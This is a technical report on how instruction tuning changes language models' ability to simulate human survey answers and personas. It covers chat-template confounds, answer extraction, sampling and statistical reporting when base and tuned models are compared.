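The tuned model is closer to people by total variation distance (TV), but its loss is more than twice the base model's. TV cannot exceed 1 however confident the model is, while the loss has no upper limit. The same answers could therefore make tuning look better in SimBench and worse in the OpinionQA comparison.

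SimBench also includes a test closer to ordinary persona prompting, in which five tuned models answered as the general population and as a specific group, such as people of one age or religion. Their scores were 1.3 to 4.6 points lower for the specific groups. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

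### The stages that narrow the answers

The reward argument applies to preference training, but SFT can narrow answers even more. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers per prompt with checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

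| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused most of the loss of diversity in both Think and Instruct. DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little left by then. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at the SFT stage mainly to the training data. Think's examples were worked reasoning from two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think SFT checkpoint, and it restored some of the diversity that Think had lost.

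Making Think answer without reasoning first did not restore the variety, so the narrowing comes from training rather than from the reasoning. Some of the narrowing is desirable, because removing wrong answers also makes answers more alike. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss in diversity remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. Opinion questions have no wrong answers to remove, and Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a dataset that includes contested topics.

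These figures come from repeated answers to one prompt, so they don't directly measure how much answers vary across a simulated population. If 60 personas always say yes and 40 always say no, the population is split 60 to 40 even though no persona's answer varies. In the OpinionQA and SimBench tests, a single prompt stands for a whole group, so the model's uncertainty has to represent all the disagreement within that group. A large set of detailed personas could supply the disagreement instead, if the model responded to their details. Xiao and colleagues' results are discouraging, since their personas' political ideology explained almost none of the variation in tuned models' moral judgements.

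Tuning can also change which answer is most common. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had Olmo 3 7B checkpoints with no assigned persona give advice on 1,652 personal situations. The share of supportive, reassuring replies was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final model. In a related set of 1,280 Reddit posts, 46.2% of people's replies were like this. If the two sets are comparable, the base model reassured less often than people do, and tuning made it reassure more often than they do.

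### Answers in the respondent's own words

In free writing, a tuned model can follow a persona less closely than its base model. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Each prompt described someone who liked, disliked or was neutral about a group, such as a Democrat who disliked Republicans, and asked for that person's opinion of the group. The base models' answers matched the stated attitude almost 80% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the tuned models' answers.

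Most of the gap arose because the tuned models rarely expressed dislike. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the tuned models' answers. When both versions had the same sentence to complete, the tuned models moralized in about 40% of their answers and the base models in about 1%. Telling the tuned models not to editorialize made them comment less but refuse more often. On the harmless topic of cargo shorts, the tuned models were slightly better than the base models at expressing an opinion that fit the prompt.

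This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that persona effects were often larger after tuning, because their forced-choice prompts don't let models refuse or moralize.

Lyman and colleagues also compared the models with 1,322 Americans who had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. The models received each person's ideology, party, socio-economic status, age and gender, and answered as that person. One pair of models couldn't do the task reliably, which left five pairs.

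The base models mentioned social groups more often than people did, and tuning brought them closer to the human rate. Tuning also made the models' words more positive, but it overshot the human level. It moved the models further from people in how often they used extreme words. Both people and the base models described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, and tuning greatly reduced this difference in the models. A developer may consider that an improvement, but it removes part of what a researcher studying hostility between the parties would want to measure.

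### Predicting individuals

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested predictions of individual behaviour on a much larger scale. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. A transcript includes the instructions, what the participant saw and every response in order. The models predicted each response, and their loss was the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the participant's actual response.

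The researchers express the difference in loss between base and tuned models as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Instruction-tuned models fit worse than base models by d = 0.11, reasoning models by 0.14 and models trained to process images by 0.07. These differences are small. If the losses were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model exceeded one from the base model about 53% of the time. But the base model fit better in almost every pair of models.

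The gap has also widened in newer Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were improving.

Overconfidence can't fully explain this gap, because it would leave a model's most probable answer unchanged. In experiments with a fixed set of choices, the tuned models' most probable answers matched people's choices less often. Adjusting the temperature would therefore not repair the fit here as it did in OpinionQA, where the task was to match group shares on two-answer opinion questions. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them.

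They also tested whether a persona improves the fit. Before each transcript, they added an interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. This changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 in both base and tuned models. The benefit remained negligible in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

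The interview may have changed the models' predictions without making them more accurate, so these results don't show that the models ignored it. The transcripts also give the models better information than a persona does. After 50 choices by the same person, their age probably adds little. Scoring only the first response in each session would show how much the persona helps when the model has no earlier responses to use.

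Even without a transcript, stating the respondent's group may help only a little. In Zhou and colleagues' survey tests on religious attendance and the other three attributes, calibrated persona prompts lowered the loss by 0.006 to 0.015 nats in four tuned models, compared with prompts that described only an American adult. In the tax example, perfect knowledge of a 15-point difference between age groups lowered the loss by only 0.011 nats, so a small benefit doesn't necessarily mean that the model predicts the group's answers poorly.

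### Single decisions and repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict people's decisions in strategic games. It mainly uses 10,050 decisions from bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games, one of them the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each pair and type of game, the winner is the model whose probabilities correlate better with what people did. The researchers left out comparisons in which a model gave too little probability to the available answers or neither model predicted people well.

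| Setting | Base model ahead | Tuned model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |

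Base models had an advantage of 9.7 to 1 in multi-round games, but tuned models had an advantage of 4.1 to 1 in one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 in lotteries. The prediction targets also differed. The models predicted one person's decision in the multi-round games and the share of people who made each choice in the one-shot games and lotteries.

The first-round results help separate the two because they use the same games and target as the later rounds. In bargaining, tuned models were clearly ahead in the first round, but base models were far ahead once the players had a history. In negotiation and persuasion, the tuned models' first-round lead was small enough to be chance, but base models were clearly ahead in later rounds.

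Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models predict what people should do. In the one-shot games, they compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. The average correlation with it was 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, so making predictions closer to the equilibrium helped tuned models match those choices. In repeated play, people retaliate, return favours and react to an opponent's reputation, so the equilibrium predicts their choices less well. The researchers also mention that tuned models may do better in one-shot games because these games are much more common in training text than any particular history of play.

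Either way, the result resembles SimBench's, where tuned models did best on questions that most people answer alike. But model size had the opposite effect in bargaining, where the base models' median advantage in correlation grew from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. A larger tuned model may therefore be better for simulating a survey but still poor for simulating a negotiation.

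Telling the models that the player was naive, expert, fair-minded, selfish or emotional did not close the gap. With each of these personas, the base model won at least 94% of the comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. But none of the personas described the actual participants, so this doesn't test whether an accurate persona would help.

The number of wins overstates the independent evidence, because Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 multi-round comparisons and models from one family tend to behave alike. Also, the participants were playing against language models, although nobody had told them this for certain.

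### Training models to resemble people

Further training can make a model fit people better. Centaur is a Llama model trained on a predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues found that it fit people better than its base model by d = 0.28 on experiments that were not in its training data. That gain is more than twice the average reduction in fit from instruction tuning.

On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5 and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 16.6, both higher than the base model. Hu and colleagues found that the ordinary version gained most on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to represent disagreement.

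Another approach is to skip instruction tuning. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that many reported failures of simulation come from telling an assistant to role-play a person. Kang instead has base models write life stories in response to open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", matches the stories to the demographics of real respondents, and puts them before the survey questions. Base models came closer to the answers in Pew Research Center surveys with these stories than with existing persona methods.

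Resembling people more closely can be a disadvantage for an assistant. Kumar and colleagues trained the final Olmo 3 model to imitate people's advice, which made its approaches about as varied as theirs. But its support more often became enabling, and its challenges often became cynical. People with experience of giving advice ranked the imitation models above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons, both for what the advice seeker would want now and for what would help in the longer term.

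## Comparing a base model with its tuned version fairly

Many comparisons of base and tuned models change more than the weights. In their main test, Shapira and colleagues gave base models plain text and tuned models a chat template. Hu and colleagues asked the two kinds of model different questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a critique of a sycophancy benchmark, defines a template confound as a feature of the prompt that varies with the thing under study but is not part of it. Reanalysis cannot separate the two, so separating them requires running the condition that the original design left out.

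### What the chat template changes

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) ran such a condition for eight pairs of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts invited the models to talk about themselves, and another model judged whether each response disclaimed an inner life ("I'm just an AI") or expressed one ("I feel").

| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
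| Disclaims an inner life | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Expresses an inner life | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

In plain text, the tuned models disclaimed 24 percentage points more often than the base models. Adding the template, with the weights unchanged, raised the rate by another 17 points. A researcher who compared only the base models in plain text with the tuned models in the template would attribute all 41 points to training. The same comparison would show expressions of an inner life falling from 5.5% to 1%, although they rose to 15% when only the weights changed.

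These effects matter for personas, though they are not persona effects, because an assigned character has to displace the Assistant. If the template strengthens the Assistant equally for every persona, the shift cancels out when personas are compared. If the template changes how closely the model follows the persona description, it changes the persona effect, and the change looks like an interaction between attribute and training stage.

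The chat template can also produce what looks like a gain from tuning. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), two tuned Qwen2.5 models had much larger margins between answers with the chat template than in plain text, although tuned models stayed ahead of base models in both formats. If a multiplier is fitted between a base model in plain text and a tuned model in chat format, part of it may therefore come from the template.

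Templates can narrow answers too. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also described time as a mirror, an architect or a currency.

### Identical prompts or native formats

Giving both models the same plain text removes the template confound but may put the tuned model at a disadvantage. The main experiment in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used the same prompt for base and tuned models. Because this might have been unfair to the tuned models, the researchers retested 21 of them using each model's own template. They also rephrased the passages as questions and answers, so the retest changed both the template and the wording.

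Giving both models the chat template can put the base model at a disadvantage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B responded to chat-formatted prompts with gibberish. The researchers compared the base model's answers to plain prompts with the tuned model's answers to chat-formatted prompts, and acknowledged that this mixes the effects of training and prompt format.

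The best prompt format depends on the question. A pollster who will use the tuned model in chat should measure it in chat. Someone who wants to know how tuning changed the weights needs a format that both models can use. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends leaving out the chat template when comparing base and tuned models. In that study, software that used models' responses to infer which models were related was 1 to 3% more accurate without the template.

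Zhou and colleagues gave the base and tuned models identical prompts, using the form and four worked examples described at the start of the report. They repeated the test with each tuned model in its own chat template, including any default system message. The four examples became earlier turns of the conversation, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 ran with reasoning switched off. Separate gains kept their advantage in Olmo 3, so the lack of a chat template did not cause the uneven scaling there. But the base models still received plain text, so the gains in this check combine the effects of training and format.

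Partly matching the prompts can still remove one confound. In the sycophancy study that compared attention heads, the tuned model kept its chat template but received the same pronoun-free wording as the base model. Differences in wording therefore can't explain why the early heads had stronger effects after tuning, though the template might.

### How SimBench reads the answers

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues told both base and tuned models that they were a group of people with certain characteristics. They asked base models to choose an option and ended the prompt with an open bracket, so that the answer letter came next. They used the probabilities of the letters as the predicted shares. They asked tuned models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option and to write the numbers in a fixed format.

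Estimating a group's opinions and answering as one of its members are different tasks. A tuned model may estimate that 60% of a group supports a tax, yet answer yes almost every time when prompted to respond as a member of that group. Its token probabilities would then be overconfident even though its estimate was accurate.

To check their choice, Hu and colleagues also read token probabilities from several tuned models. Each scored much higher with stated percentages. With token probabilities, many of the tuned models scored far below zero, which is worse than giving every option the same probability, while the base models did reasonably well.

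This justifies using stated percentages to get the best predictions from a tuned model. But it also means the apparent effect of tuning depends heavily on how the researcher extracts predictions from the models. If Hu and colleagues had used token probabilities throughout, tuning would probably have looked harmful in many of these pairs.

Their check doesn't show how well base models would do if they had to state percentages, perhaps after a few worked examples. It also doesn't include the tuned models' token probabilities with a fitted temperature. In Zhou and colleagues' survey comparison, fitting the temperature removed nearly all of the tuned models' extra loss. Adding either condition would help show how much of the SimBench gain comes from training.

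### First tokens and written answers

Token probabilities can also misrepresent the answer a tuned model would generate. Suppose the model's first-token probabilities are 0.90 for "I", 0.06 for "A" and 0.04 for "B". A researcher who compares only the letters will record A as the answer. But the model will usually begin with "I", and its full response might be "I would leave the money in the bank", which is option B. A base model prompted with several examples followed by "Answer:" is more likely to begin with a letter.

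*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the most probable letter differed from the written answer when six tuned models answered opinion questions. The two differed up to 66.2% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which also refused up to about half of the questions. Larger Llama 2 models had fewer mismatches. Asking the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatches but did not eliminate them. Refusals explained only some of the mismatches.

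A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found written answers more robust than first-token answers to changes in the prompt, except where the two already agreed. The models tested are old, and the problem seems smaller in the persona experiments. In Zhou and colleagues' chat check, the combined probability of the answer letters averaged 0.94 to 1.00 in every tuned model, so these models would rarely begin with another word. This doesn't show that a model would choose the same option after writing a paragraph in character.

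A larger persona effect on answer letters may also reflect a better ability to choose letters. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested this distinction on 88,910 factual multiple-choice questions. They turned each option into a plain statement and checked whether the true one had the lowest perplexity. For a statement of N tokens, this is

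perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

Across 95 models, tuning made little difference to accuracy on the statements but greatly improved accuracy on ordinary prompts. Scoring the options inside the original question gave results similar to those from prompting, so the difference between probabilities and written text doesn't fully explain the contrast. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into a choice.

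If personas work the same way, stronger links between attributes and preferences may not explain all of the growth in forced-choice persona effects after tuning. This could be tested by putting the same persona description before "I put half of my savings into the café" and "I left the money in the bank", then comparing the probabilities that the base and tuned models assign to each sentence. If the persona effect grew only in the multiple-choice version, that would point to better answer selection.

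However, the study did not use personas. In most models, the two most probable statements had almost equal perplexities, so the measure may miss real changes. The prompted comparison also mixes the effects of training and format, because tuned models received a different closing question and, where available, a chat template.

### Examples, answer order and rounding

Worked examples can push a model towards a particular letter. When Wang and colleagues added an example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C as Llama 2 70B's answer to about 85% of questions. When the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a letter, the figure was 32%.

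Such a push cancels out when the persona effect is measured in log odds, but it can create a ceiling effect when percentages are used. If the examples move only the tuned model close to 100% A, tuning will seem to have weakened the persona effect. Zhou and colleagues' examples use each letter twice, which should limit this problem.

Answer order can distort even log odds if a persona changes the model's preference for whichever option comes first. Say a risk-seeking persona raises the log odds of investing in the café by 1.0 in both models, but in the tuned model also adds 0.4 to the log odds of the first option. The tuned model's measured effect is then 1.4 if investing is listed first and 0.6 if it is listed second. Researchers who tested only one order would conclude that tuning had strengthened or weakened the link between risk appetite and investing, depending on the order they used.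 Averaging the two orders gives the correct effect of 1.0.

Zhou and colleagues repeated their main experiment with the options swapped. The persona effects in the two orders correlated at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the checkpoint. In Qwen3.5, separate gains improved predictions by 1.13 points in the original order but worsened them by 0.53 in the reversed one. Both intervals include zero, so the reversal may be noise, but it is a reason to be cautious about small results from a single order.

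Rounding can also create spurious differences. To save memory, researchers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Running the same prompts in a different batch size can change how the numbers round. In Zhou and colleagues' checks, changing the batch size shifted individual log odds by at most 1.0 in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but by as much as 2.25 in the tuned Qwen2.5.

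A full rerun of Qwen2.5 in 32-bit arithmetic supported the main result. Persona effects typically changed by 0.09 log odds in the base model (7% of their usual size) and 0.31 in the tuned one (5%), and the advantage of separate gains went from 1.23 to 1.28 points. Small effects are more vulnerable to rounding error, as the tests with full profiles showed. An interaction combines the rounding errors of four measurements, so it needs this check more than a single-attribute effect does.

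### Sampling and missing answers

Researchers who can't read a model's probabilities have to sample answers, and sampling can hide effects in a confident model. On school mathematics problems, the tuned Gemma4-31B in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, while the base model spread its probability more widely. If a persona lowered such a probability from 0.995 to 0.98, the log odds would fall by 1.4, a substantial effect, but the expected number of less likely answers in 100 samples would rise only from 0.5 to 2.

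Sampling settings can also distort the comparison. A temperature of 0.8 multiplies all log odds by 1.25. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, so a persona that moves the probability of A from 55% to 95% has no visible effect, while one that moves it from 49% to 51% appears to change every answer. Some software also removes the least probable tokens before sampling. With a common cutoff of 95%, an answer with a probability of 4% disappears if the other answer has 96%. Using the same settings for both models doesn't solve this, because the more confident model loses more of its less probable answers.

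Missing answers can make two personas appear to differ in their choices when they don't. Suppose that each persona would choose A 60 times out of 100 and B 40 times, but the tuned model refuses to give half of the A answers for one of them. That persona has 30 valid A answers and 40 valid B answers, so its share of A falls to 43%. If the base model never refuses, tuning seems to have created a persona effect of 17 percentage points on the choice, when it only made the model withhold some answers for one persona. Reporting the refusal rate for each persona would reveal the problem.

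Base models tend to lose answers because they don't follow the required format. Shapira and colleagues dropped any pair in which either model gave the permitted answers an average probability below 80%. Several of their prompt variants, including one in natural language, failed because the base models gave those answers far too little probability. The remaining results therefore apply to prompts that base models can follow.

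An interview can reduce this problem without offering the model any options. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Qwen3-14B Base continued an interview as the participant, and another model matched its words to the survey's options. This worked for 80 to 84% of responses, with little difference between political groups. The similar rates make selective loss less likely, but the unmatched answers could still differ in content.

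### The wording of the persona

Native formats often change the wording along with the template. The prompt for a tuned model is typically "You are a Hispanic woman", whereas a base model may continue an interview or a third-person description. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared these formats in five tuned models. They also varied whether the prompt stated gender and ethnicity outright, listed them as categories, or implied them through a title and surname, as in "Ms. Garcia".

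All the prompts were in English, but some models wrote self-descriptions in another language when the persona was Hispanic. The table shows how often this happened when the prompt stated the identity outright.

| Model | "You are ..." | "Think of ..." | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 72.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.5% | 69.5% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3% | 2.8% | 12.6% |

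Changing from the second to the third person made the switch more common in two models and less common in the other two, so a base model and its tuned version could also differ in how they respond to grammatical person. When a name implied the identity, the rates were close to zero in every format.

Interviews and names also produced fewer stereotyped words. In OLMo-2-7B, the interview format brought survey answers somewhat closer to people's. The average distance was 0.12 to 0.14, depending on how the prompt gave the identity, compared with 0.14 for direct instructions. Lutz and colleagues didn't test base models, but interviews are a promising format for both kinds of model because they are also ordinary documents that a base model can continue.

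*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way a prompt conveys a user's identity can affect whether a study finds differences between personas. The personas described the user, not a character for the model to play. The study tested seven tuned models on 24 combinations of a task and a user attribute (age, gender or ethnicity). Names in the system message produced significant differences between personas in 1 combination, past conversations with real people in 9, and identities stated in the user's message in 20.

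Results from different cues had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, but those correlations include differences between questions and models. Two cues can therefore produce similar results for which questions usually get a yes, but different results for the much smaller differences between personas. On two tasks, the difference between Black and White users changed direction depending on whether the model was given past conversations or an explicit statement of race.

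Weeber and colleagues think position also matters, since the user's message comes after the system message. If a tuned model gets its persona in a system message and a base model gets it just before the question, position may explain part of the difference between them. Rewording also weakened predictions based on earlier gains in Zhou and colleagues' study. Testing both models on the same set of wordings makes researchers less likely to mistake a quirk of one sentence for an effect of training.

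### Crossing checkpoint and format

Testing both checkpoints in both formats separates training from the template. The persona description, worked examples and method of reading the answer should be the same in all four conditions. Here are some invented persona effects in log odds:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Tuned model | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The table's rows differ only in training, and its columns only in format. Training adds 0.4 to the persona effect in plain text and 1.9 in chat. The chat template lowers the effect by 0.3 in the base model and raises it by 1.2 in the tuned model.

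The native comparison sets the base model in plain text (0.8) against the tuned model in chat (2.4), so the difference of 1.6 combines the effects of training and format. We can divide it into the effect of training in plain text plus the effect of the template in the tuned model (0.4 + 1.2), or into the effect of the template in the base model plus the effect of training in chat (−0.3 + 1.9). Neither division is more correct, because the effect of training depends on the format. The effect is 1.5 larger in chat than in plain text (1.9 − 0.4), and the two divisions would match only if this interaction were zero.

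To study leakage, the researcher would need this table for both target and non-target answers, because the template, like tuning, could scale the persona's effects on both without changing their ratio.

Maczan's study has three of the four conditions, as do Zhou and colleagues' main experiment and chat check combined. Shapira and colleagues ran all four for their strategic games. Base models predicted people better than tuned models by 9.7 wins to 1 in native formats, 5.0 to 1 when both were given plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both were given the chat template, so their lead can't be due to the template alone. The ratio may be higher in native formats because those formats exaggerated the lead, but the filters could also have left different pairs in each comparison.

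Of all the conditions, the base model with the chat template is the most likely to fail. If the model gives the answer letters little probability, a small persona effect shows only that it can't use the format. The researcher could then replace the template's special markers with ordinary labels such as "Interviewer" and "Participant" and give this version to both models. Since both can use this format, comparing their results would isolate the effect of training. The effect of the markers could be isolated by comparing the tuned model's results on this version with its results on the chat template.

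## How to report persona effects across model variants

Until somebody shows otherwise, a persona effect is a finding about one checkpoint and one prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested whether measurements of how risk appetite changes one model's answers could be reused for another model, or for the same model with a reworded prompt. Reusing them hardly ever helped across models and usually didn't help after rewording.

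### Borrowing gains from another model

Zhou and colleagues applied the separate gains from each of their seven checkpoint pairs to the base effects of the other six, which makes 42 transfers. Some models respond more strongly to every persona, so each transfer could also fit one number, β, on the target pair's own data:

predicted tuned effect = β × borrowed gain × base effect

They compared this with shared scaling, which also fits one number on the target pair but uses nothing from other pairs. The borrowed gains made worse predictions than shared scaling on new questions in 40 of the 42 transfers, significantly worse in 29, and significantly better in none. Olmo 3's own separate gains did 3.1 points better than shared scaling, whereas gains borrowed from the other six pairs did 1.8 points worse on average.

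One reason is that β can't flatten a misleading pattern. The researchers tried a second version that replaced β × borrowed gain with u + v × borrowed gain, so that setting v to zero ignores the borrowed pattern. This removed all the significant losses, but the median improvement over shared scaling was 0.03 points, and with Qwen2.5 run in 32-bit precision, no transfer was significantly better. A transfer may therefore seem to work only because of the numbers fitted on the new model.

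This was a weak test for some targets. OLMo-2's own separate gains did no better than shared scaling, so a borrowed pattern had little to add. That limitation doesn't apply to Olmo 3. In simulations, noise in the borrowed gains accounted for a median of only 8% of the gap between borrowed and refitted gains. Neither Tülu 3 nor Llama 3.1 benefited significantly from the other's pattern, even though they share a base model.

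### Changing the prompt

The reworded prompts described the persona in the third person and asked for "the respondent's selection". In all six pairs tested, gains refitted on the new wording predicted better than the old gains with one multiplier, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. The old gains predicted worse than shared scaling in Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1, but still predicted about one point better in Qwen3.

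Old gains transferred better when only the four worked examples changed. Those learned from two prompt formats still beat shared scaling in four of the six pairs. A researcher who replaces only the examples may be able to keep an earlier measurement, but one who rewrites the persona sentence should expect to measure again.

It is easy to miss this problem by correlating the old gains with the new ones. Suppose that tuning multiplies the effect of risk appetite by 2.2 and that of gender by 1.8 under the old wording, but by 1.8 and 2.2 under the new one. Without subtracting the averages, the correlation is

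(2.2 × 1.8 + 1.8 × 2.2) / (2.2² + 1.8²) ≈ 0.98

Both sets of gains average 2, which makes them appear to agree almost perfectly. Once we subtract that average, their correlation is −1. If the base effects are equally large, the old gains produce about four times the squared error of a single gain of 2. In the real data, subtracting the shared average reduced correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.63.

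They also tested rewording within single tuned models. The table shows how well the persona effects under the old wording predicted those under the new wording, measured by Q² on new questions.

| Tuned model | Old effects unchanged | One multiplier | Separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |

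In Qwen3, rewording mainly changed the overall strength of the persona effects, which a single multiplier can correct. In Olmo 3, the best single multiplier made no difference but separate multipliers did, so the rewording changed how strongly the model responded to particular attributes.

Measuring again is practical for small open models. In 11 of 12 settings, simple refitting needed 16 to 32 questions per attribute to outperform the old gains scaled by one multiplier. Sixteen questions per attribute means about 9,200 prompts for a checkpoint pair. With less data, pulling the new gains towards a common value helped, and pulling them towards the old gains instead had no detectable advantage.

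### When only one effect is significant

Researchers who measure the persona effect in both models can still draw the wrong conclusion, most often by comparing whether the effect is significant in each model instead of testing the difference between the two effects.

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, stress that the problem goes beyond the arbitrariness of any threshold. An effect 2.5 standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 0.01, while an effect one standard error from zero has a p-value of 0.32. If the estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, the effects differ by only 1.1 times the standard error of their difference, despite their very different p-values.

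The mistake is common even in leading journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 papers and found 157 whose authors might have been tempted to make it. In 78 of these, the authors correctly tested the difference, and in the other 79 they made the mistake at least once. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues thought the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the faulty papers, so the mistake doesn't always lead to a false conclusion.

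Comparing significance can also hide a real change. Here is some invented leakage for six questions, where positive values mean that the risk-seeking persona leans more towards the vivid colour:

| Question | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
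| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 95% interval | −0.27 to 0.87 | −0.05 to 1.05 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

Neither model's leakage is statistically significant on its own, but the increase from one model to the other clearly is. Leakage varies greatly from question to question, which makes both averages uncertain, but it varies in the same way in both models. The correct test therefore subtracts one model's leakage from the other's on each question, which removes the shared variation, and then checks whether the average difference is zero.

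The same standard error follows from a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing two models on the same questions. With r for the correlation between their results, it is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is 0.99. If the models had answered different questions, r would be zero and the standard error would be 0.31, larger than the increase of 0.2. A reader who sees only the two separate intervals can't tell these cases apart. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference with its own standard error.

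It's easy to make the same mistake with the gains in the seven checkpoint pairs. Separate gains significantly outperform shared scaling in Olmo 3 but not in Tülu 3. However, the two intervals overlap widely, so the results don't show that tuning was less uniform in Olmo 3 than in Tülu 3.

### Counting questions instead of prompts

All these calculations depend on the number of independent observations. A persona experiment can use 65,000 prompts but only 226 questions. If one question happens to link risk with bright colours, all the prompts that use it will share that association.

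Clustered standard errors account for this. Miller's formula is equivalent to adding up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster, squaring each cluster's total, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by n, the number of results. Deviations in the same direction add up to a larger total, which makes the standard error larger. Unrelated deviations tend to cancel out. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages.

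The standard error of a persona effect depends on whether worlds that share a question shift independently. Suppose half of the 477 held-out worlds in the neutrality tests by Ren and colleagues shifted. The standard error would be 2.3 percentage points if the worlds were independent, and 7.9 points if all the worlds that share one of the 40 questions shifted together. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two. The neutrality gap is large enough to be distinguishable from sampling error at either value, but many smaller differences between models would not be.

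For averages, the clustered formula is enough. For ratios and fitted gains, the easiest approach is to resample whole questions. A researcher with 60 questions draws 60 at random with replacement. Each question keeps all its answers, from every persona, both checkpoints and both answer orders. She recalculates everything, including any fitted gains, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Zhou and colleagues used up to 100,000 resamples.

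Persona experiments with few questions usually need wider confidence intervals than the standard formulas give. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that these formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, tend to understate uncertainty dramatically on benchmarks with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints". For the six questions above, the 95% interval has to extend 2.57 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96.

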